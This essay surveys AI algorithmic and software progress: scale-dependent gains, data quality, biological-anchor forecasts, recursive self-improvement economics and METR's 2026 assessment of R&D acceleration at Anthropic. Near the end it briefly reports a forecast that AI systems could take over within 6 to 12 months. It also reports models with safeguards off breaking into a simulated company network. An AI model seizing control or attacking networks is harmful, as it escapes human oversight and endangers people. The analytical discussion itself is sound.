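Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes directly. The oldest design they compared is the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The newer ones are Transformers, the design behind today's language models, which use attention to draw on all the earlier tokens at once. The team took a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss.

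Most of the compute-equivalent gains were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising earlier in each layer (normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range). The Adam optimizer gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler optimizer, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and a newer function inside each unit gave 1.17. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made less than a 5% difference.

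Together, the changes helped much less than their separate gains would predict. Multiplying those gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the product was 3.55-fold and the measured improvement was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than in its original one.

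The team couldn't test some changes well at this size. Other researchers estimate that these changes multiply the gain by a further factor of about 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total gain is then roughly 76-fold, whereas the 2024 equation implied about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

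### A few inventions that grow with scale

Most of the unexplained progress may come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's lead grew as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, Transformers with and without the changes introduced after 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate.

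The other scale-dependent change came when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had favoured larger models over more data. The mistake did little harm in small training runs, but the imbalance between model size and data got worse as compute budgets grew.

The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

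- The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, still trained with Kaplan's balance of size and data, gives a factor of 352.
- Correcting the balance gives 3.7.
- Everything else they included gives 2.6.

The product is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit among them is by their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain.

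This result depends on a very large extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. The 2023 budget is about 130,000 times as large. Even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents were a quarter smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were a quarter larger. An earlier version of the paper also gave 2.23-fold progress a year instead of 2.1. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but almost none learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

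### Apparent progress without new inventions

Scale dependence can make software seem to improve even when nobody is inventing anything. In the same earlier version that Epoch AI describes, for example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

1. Computation rose 30-fold, and the advantage grew by a factor of 26 / 6.3, or about 4.13.
2. If the advantage grows as a power of computation, the exponent is ln 4.13 / ln 30, or about 0.417.
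3. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage grows by 4.1^0.417, or about 1.8-fold a year.

If every developer had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and nobody had improved it for the next seven years, a researcher who compared each year's models with LSTMs would still report software progress of 1.8-fold a year, or about 60-fold over the whole period. Comparing the same models with the 2018 Transformer would show no progress. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues get 63% a year against the LSTM and 0% against a standard Transformer for the same series of models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the error in the LSTM comparison as mistaking one invention's growing lead for a series of new inventions.

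If this explanation is right, much of software progress would stop without growth in computation, which also matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own research. Small developers would gain far less from software progress than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is perhaps 20-fold, which is smaller than the gain from a decade of improvement in chips.

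But it may be wrong, at least for recent models. One reader of an essay by Byrnes pointed out that the 2024 data include many post-2018 models trained with different amounts of computation. If later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same amount, the equation should in principle have shown no progress. The data are too noisy to settle this. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the scaling exponents could change, and these predicted the models' results about as well as the one they chose.

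Anson Ho points out that AI's abilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation. A lead that grows only with computation can't explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) had already argued that data was the main cause. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba, and says their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages. Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to match the abilities that developers test.

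Millidge also pointed to spending on training data. Two companies that produce it, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from the leading AI laboratories. The money paid for experts' worked examples and for copies of popular websites in which models can practise. Millidge compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which experts tried to put their reasoning directly into computer programs. He took the need for so much of this data as a sign that AI still lacks something essential about learning, and moved his forecast for human-level AI somewhat later.

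Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed testing his view by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computation. Patel and Han ran a version of this test a year later. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first text collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The last, UltraFineWeb, was far larger, and its makers trained a program to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and texts with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

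At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, or 1.51 a year. Six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year. Here too the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains imply. It was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold.

This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but there are good reasons not to apply the ratio to leading models. Small networks have little capacity to waste, so they benefit a lot from careful filtering, whereas very large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many recipe changes were also meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down rather than to save computation, and that benefit doesn't show up in a small run. On the other side, Patel and Han left out artificial and expert-written data,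 which Millidge considers especially important.

How much a dataset improves efficiency also depends on the test, because data that helps a model learn one thing efficiently can be useless or worse for another. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older Reddit-based text. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English prose.

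In 2025, Ho and colleagues tested whether developers were simply training models to do well on the benchmarks they report. They compared models' ability scores on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their scores on benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference could have been due to chance. So the gains from better data seem to carry over to other tests, though perhaps not to all the work that people do.

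The strongest objection to crediting data is that data and algorithms are hard to separate. Another reader of Byrnes's essay cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely from games against itself. Those games were its data, but a better algorithm produced them. Similarly, worked problems with checkable answers became much more valuable once developers learned to use them in reinforcement learning. Epoch's Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude models trained on artificial data or by distillation, and still found very fast progress.

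The threefold and tenfold figures in the table may describe two kinds of progress with different causes. The 2024 equation describes how well models predict a fixed set of texts. Carefully chosen training data helps only slightly with that, and a scale-dependent lead over the LSTM can explain much of the progress on this measure. Later estimates mostly use benchmarks, where well-chosen data helps a great deal.

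### Byrnes's breakdown

The essay those readers were answering is Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In it he divides the progress of language models into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Architecture, optimizers | The Transformer and the corrected scaling law, then less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer prompts | Attention that needs less memory | Probably very important, but he can't put a number on it |
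| Tuning to the hardware | Faster code, less precise numbers | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, distillation | Large, especially on benchmarks |
| New kinds of training and use | Reasoning, images, tools | Important, but not a matter of efficiency |

The tenfold figure amounts to about 30% a year, not far from the 24% that Patel and Han later measured for recipes. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model.

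Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, tuning the code to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible. Cheaper hardware and better-tuned code don't reduce the number of operations. If his factors for learning methods and data are right, the computation needed fell 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

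Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods and more efficient running of models brought about a fourfold gain a year in 2025. He suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but connecting them is difficult, so it can use only 40% of their top speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain again. This is consistent with figures from one reader, in which large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' top speed from 2019 to 2024, so the engineers' work mostly kept pace with larger clusters.

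The same reader thought Byrnes's figure for learning methods was much too low. Byrnes had relied on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested only a few changes and stopped in 2023. Recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot use many other changes, including Muon, which the reader says gives a twofold saving by itself. Byrnes had raised his estimate from 3- to 5-fold to 10-fold after similar comments, so the number isn't very stable.

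The reader also pointed out that Gopher used about a tenth as much computation as two later families of models to reach the same score on a common-sense test, although nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody can tell from published information which of them is right.

A more basic disagreement is about Byrnes's last category. Reinforcement learning lets a small model do what only a larger one could do before, which is a compute-equivalent gain by the usual definition. Counting it would make recent progress in methods look much faster. He reasonably left it out because he was examining claims about pretraining, but this makes his total a poor guide to how quickly AI as a whole is improving.

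### Is sample efficiency improving?

The main estimates measure computation. A model can need less of it because it is smaller, because its data is better, or because it learns more from each token, so none of these estimates isolates sample efficiency.

The 2024 equation comes closest, because it has separate growth rates for the value of a parameter and the value of a token. Most of the improvement appeared to come from tokens becoming more valuable. But Anson Ho calls this weak evidence, because the margins of error were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Even a precise result wouldn't settle the matter, since a token can become more valuable when developers choose better text as well as when networks learn better.

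Researchers have measured sample efficiency directly in reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, who compared how much experience successive systems needed to reach fixed scores in Atari games and simulated physics tasks. The best systems' sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months. The improvements came partly from reusing old experience and from world models, so some of them, such as those in EfficientZero V2, required extra computation.

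For language models, the evidence is thinner and points to slower progress. The training contest that Gundlach analysed in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* suggests that learning efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year when model size and text source are fixed. Patel and Han's result for training recipes implies a smaller gain. The 2025 recipe needed about half as many tokens as the 2019 one, if the 3.7-fold reduction in computation is split equally between smaller models and fewer tokens, as the corrected scaling law roughly recommends. Even at 1.6-fold a year, models would take about 23 years to close a 50,000-fold gap with people, though much of that gap comes from text on subjects that no single person learns.

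In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that learning efficiency has improved much and argues that developers have mainly broadened and improved their training data. Citing Epoch, he says that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can distil a leading model through its public interface, but it can't extract training tricks or details of the architecture that way. Patel reasons that if those secrets were driving progress, rivals would find it harder to catch up.

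The argument has some force, but methods spread too. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs, researchers change employers, and rivals can make the same discoveries themselves. Any fast software progress would also produce a short lag, as long as it spreads. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it halves about every three and a half months. A rival with half the leader's computation would then be less than four months behind, whether the improvement came from data or from a better way of learning.

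## How have forecasts of human-level AI used scale and efficiency?

Forecasters who know how fast computation and software are improving still need to estimate how much computation would be enough for human-level AI. The oldest method is to estimate how much computation the brain does.

### Computers as powerful as brains

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, because researchers had already written programs that did a similar job:

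1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, so it should be worth about 75 trillion instructions a second. Moravec rounded this up to 100 trillion.
4. Computers were improving fast enough for cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

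Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. A high-end graphics card from 2022 performs roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. He expected suitable programs to follow once researchers had fast enough machines, so his forecast rests almost entirely on scale. His target also includes only the computation needed to run a mind and omits the computation a neural network needs to learn first.

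### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Ajeya Cotra also counted the computation needed for learning. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, that this would probably require AI about as smart as people.

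Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and when someone could afford it. Since nobody knew the first figure, she used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, and gave each a probability:

| Anchor | What training would require | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does by about age 32 | 5% |
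| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with training examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples that last weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation all animals have done since neurons first appeared | 10% |

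The other 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The horizon is how much experience a network needs before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but someone who runs a company may wait years for it. If each example takes an hour of experience instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation.

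The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by many orders of magnitude. Cotra's central guess was that a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She set the target higher than that because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. The evolution anchor covers every animal from the first with neurons to modern humans, as *Revisiting the evolution anchor* explains. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, most of them tiny worms, each doing 10⁴ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

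For the years after 2025, Ajeya Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years and that computation per dollar would double every two and a half. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these rates make effective compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as additional computation, grow about 2.5-fold a year. She estimated the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that someone could afford the training computation it requires by then. That chance reached 50% in about 2050.

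Her rate of algorithmic improvement, about 1.3-fold a year, is much slower than most later estimates. She also started from a shaky estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noted that she got this figure by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

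Cotra has since shortened her forecast several times. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought AI could transform the world by automating research alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revised inputs alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and a 2025 review by John Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute. In February 2026, Epoch AI put her latest estimate in the 2030s.

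In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In early March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that even her short-term forecasts felt much too conservative.

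### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected forecasts based on the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He thought the brain's computation was no better a guide than its power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that a machine will use a different algorithm from the brain's, and until someone knows that algorithm, the brain's computation is almost no help in estimating how much the machine will need. A good enough idea could cut the requirement by many orders of magnitude, he argued, and such ideas don't arrive at a steady rate.

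Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra hadn't assumed AI would work like a brain. He valued her report mainly for two conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions. The first, he wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, was that AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within about a decade. The second was that, at the growth rates she assumed, even some of the most demanding targets would probably become affordable this century. If something other than computation then held AI back, developers would have strong incentives and several decades to solve the problem.

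This reply supports a latest plausible date better than it supports a median. If plain scaling would eventually be enough, a better algorithm could only make that date earlier. But estimating a median of 2050 requires assigning a probability to each target, and those probabilities depend on algorithms nobody had found.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, praised Cotra's model and kept its arithmetic, but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation required, according to *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors*. The essay argues that estimating this requirement is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

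### Waiting for an algorithm

Byrnes also starts from the brain's computation, but he thinks developers already have enough computing power. If Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations a second is right, a brain does 10²³ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. If someone knew an algorithm as good as the brain's, a single consumer graphics card could learn at roughly a person's pace. A thousand cards could do 32 years of learning in about 12 days, if the work could be divided among them.

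On this view, more chips hardly affect when human-level AI becomes possible. The date depends on when someone finds the algorithm. There might be little warning, because a small group could go from a promising idea to a very capable system without building a large data centre.

Bouchard agrees that an algorithm is missing but expects the search to take much longer. The premise they share doesn't show which of them is right. If researchers have the same chance of finding the algorithm every year, the median wait is 34 years at a 2% chance and under seven years at 10%. There is no good way to choose between these figures, since nobody has made a discovery of this kind before and partial progress is hard to recognise.

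Byrnes expects rapid change after the discovery because of his view of the brain's computation, but that view doesn't help him predict when the discovery will come. Bouchard expects a long wait because nobody knows how to close the gap, but that was also true of many problems shortly before someone solved them. An efficiency-based forecast is therefore harder to test than Cotra's, which included growth rates that people could check within a few years.

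### How long a millionfold gain takes

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much effective compute as the best system has today. The number is arbitrary, but it makes the forecasts easy to compare. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is:

years = ln(1,000,000) / ln(g)

If training computation grows fourfold a year and software doesn't improve, g is 4 and the wait is 10 years. If software also improves threefold a year, g is 12 and the wait is 5.6 years. If software instead improves tenfold a year, g is 40 and the wait is 3.7 years. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, the wait would be about 15 years.

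Faster growth also makes the choice of target less important. The unadjusted lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which would take about 43 years to cover at Cotra's rate but only 16 years if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At the twelvefold rate, setting the target a thousand times too low would make a forecast less than three years too early.

These calculations treat software gains and growth in computation as independent. If software gains depend on scale, the forecast stays the same while computation grows fourfold a year, but changes a lot if that growth slows. In the scale-dependent rows below, software gains come entirely from growth in computation, and they equal those in the independent case when computation grows fourfold a year.

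| Software progress at present growth in computation | Computation grows 4 times a year | 2 times a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 3 times a year, independent of scale | 5.6 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| 3 times a year, entirely scale-dependent | 5.6 | 11.1 | Never |
| 10 times a year, independent of scale | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 10 times a year, entirely scale-dependent | 3.7 | 7.5 | Never |

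The truth probably lies between the independent and scale-dependent rows. Forethought uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with growing and fixed computation. As computation grew, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With computation fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

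At the slower rate, a millionfold gain without any growth in computation would take about 22 years. It may take longer, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which developers can't do again.

Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress: each increase in computation may make new inventions worth finding. Past gains at small scales may therefore be a poor guide to what researchers could discover with much larger training runs. This dependence on scale weakens the case for using past software progress to predict either faster or slower progress.

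### When AI improves its own algorithms

The table also assumes that software progress stays steady. Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research, because better algorithms would make AI better at finding further improvements. If this feedback causes runaway progress without an increase in the supply of chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

Much of the debate is about one number, *r*, the return to software research. If doubling all the research ever done multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, then an *r* of 1 means efficiency doubles and an *r* of 2 means it quadruples. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do on the same chips. The ratio between the time one doubling takes and the time the previous one took is then:

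2^(1/r − 1)

With *r* at 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 29% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. With *r* at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the explosion dies out. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that software improves threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise them. But they also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research, which makes *r* look too high. Anson Ho thinks a lack of computing power will probably prevent an explosion, but he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year at about 15%.

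Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and reason roughly as follows:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more effort seems to produce about 1% more efficiency.
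2. Making software 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. Progress accelerates by itself if those 0.065 points add more than 1% to research effort. That works out to about 15% for each full point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, less than the 15% required for the feedback to sustain itself. The researchers think the effect of each point is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

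This conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. If software improves tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the work people do. If staff and computation for experiments contribute equally to research, a fourfold gain for staff only doubles total research effort, which would be about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

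Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways the feedback could weaken. If AI speeds up only one of two processes that each take half the computation, even eliminating that process's computation would only halve the total. In their most extreme version of scale dependence, capability equals training computation multiplied by either computation or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With computation at 100, raising algorithm quality from 100 to a million leaves capability at 10,000.

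Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks scale dependence is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. He agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that it makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but says the size of the effect depends on how companies measure progress. Companies exaggerate their progress if they compare their latest methods with a design as old as the LSTM, but mostly avoid this if they compare them with methods from a few months earlier. Davidson guesses that they do the latter, and if so, their figures are only slightly inflated. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

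### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

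Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate uses METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

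*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

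Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR staff saw that evidence, so their judgment deserves some weight, but they say much of it could be interpreted in several ways. The public evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, and AI research may be advancing faster on those tasks than on messier ones.

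METR's finding is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can double the pace of progress while developers keep adding staff and chips, but the feedback may still be too weak to keep progress accelerating if they stop.

### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires more than doubling software progress, because training computation isn't growing any faster. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In the earlier example, computation grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so effective compute must grow 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. Computation still grows only fourfold, so software must improve 36-fold. A millionfold gain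 in effective compute would then take 2.8 years instead of 5.6.

On a logarithmic scale, software is then improving 3.3 times as fast as before. If it had been improving tenfold a year, it would now have to improve 400-fold, which is 2.6 times as fast on the same scale. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times and assumes that labour and computation for experiments are equally important. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast for software to improve that much faster. She raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, although people are often poor judges of how much AI helps them.

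Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's figures to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Their main target is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
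|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model many times and keep only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

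Only the full model includes further acceleration as AI takes over more research. Keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues also mention a simple model by Davidson, which produces superintelligence in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens.

All six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

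The methods agree partly because they share evidence, much of it from one company. The February date also relies on model runs that match this speed-up. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so those runs are outliers from a model that has just been badly wrong. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included all developers, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

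Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Patel, who had stressed how inefficiently models learn, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

Byrnes and Bouchard think the important question is whether faster research will find the missing algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers may be good at improvements that benchmarks can measure but worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. They also think a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm along the way.

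## Which measure best predicts when machines surpass people?

Every forecast so far extrapolates some measure and assumes that machines will surpass people once it is high enough. To be useful, a measure has to be available before that happens. It should also show which kinds of work machines will surpass people in first, and its trend should give roughly the right date. Recent results in four domains show that no measure in use does all three well.

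### Four domains

Machines have gone furthest in research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time, and many other results relied on it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation ten days earlier with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That conjecture, which is related to prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

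In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would outperform expert hackers at breaking into a well-guarded company.

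Driving is harder to classify. Waymo's cars have covered about 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company's published comparisons show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. But Waymo operates only in certain areas. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles using its software, but they have to supervise it.

Robots are the furthest behind. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this is a narrow job. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

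The table rates each measure on these cases.

| Measure | Known beforehand? | Ranks the domains? | Dates the crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Yes, on small tasks | Only alongside the supply of practice | No |
| Parameter efficiency | Roughly, for stored facts | No | No |
| Raw training computation | Yes, if developers disclose it | No | Poorly |
| Software progress | Mostly in hindsight | No | Only with a target |
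| Effective compute | Mostly in hindsight | No | Only with a target |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, before post-training starts | No | Badly so far |
| Ability index | Yes | Slightly, through sub-indexes | To within months, while the trend holds |
| Task length | Yes, mainly for software | No | To within months, while the trend holds |

### Efficiency and computation

Sample efficiency alone would have predicted that people would stay ahead in all four domains, because they need far less data in each. That prediction is wrong for mathematics and probably for hacking. The measure predicts better when combined with how much practice a model can get. A model can attempt millions of proofs or break-ins on a computer and find out at once which ones worked, whereas a robot has to move real objects in real time. But the amount of practice then accounts for most of the combined measure's predictive power.

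Parameter efficiency is an even worse predictor. Hinton was right that machines can hold more facts than people, but his ratio is the same whatever the task. The ratio for stored facts also seems to have changed little since 2023, so it can't explain why machines started to solve famous problems in 2026.

Raw computation used to be a better guide than it is now. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet it scores 2.65 on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress.

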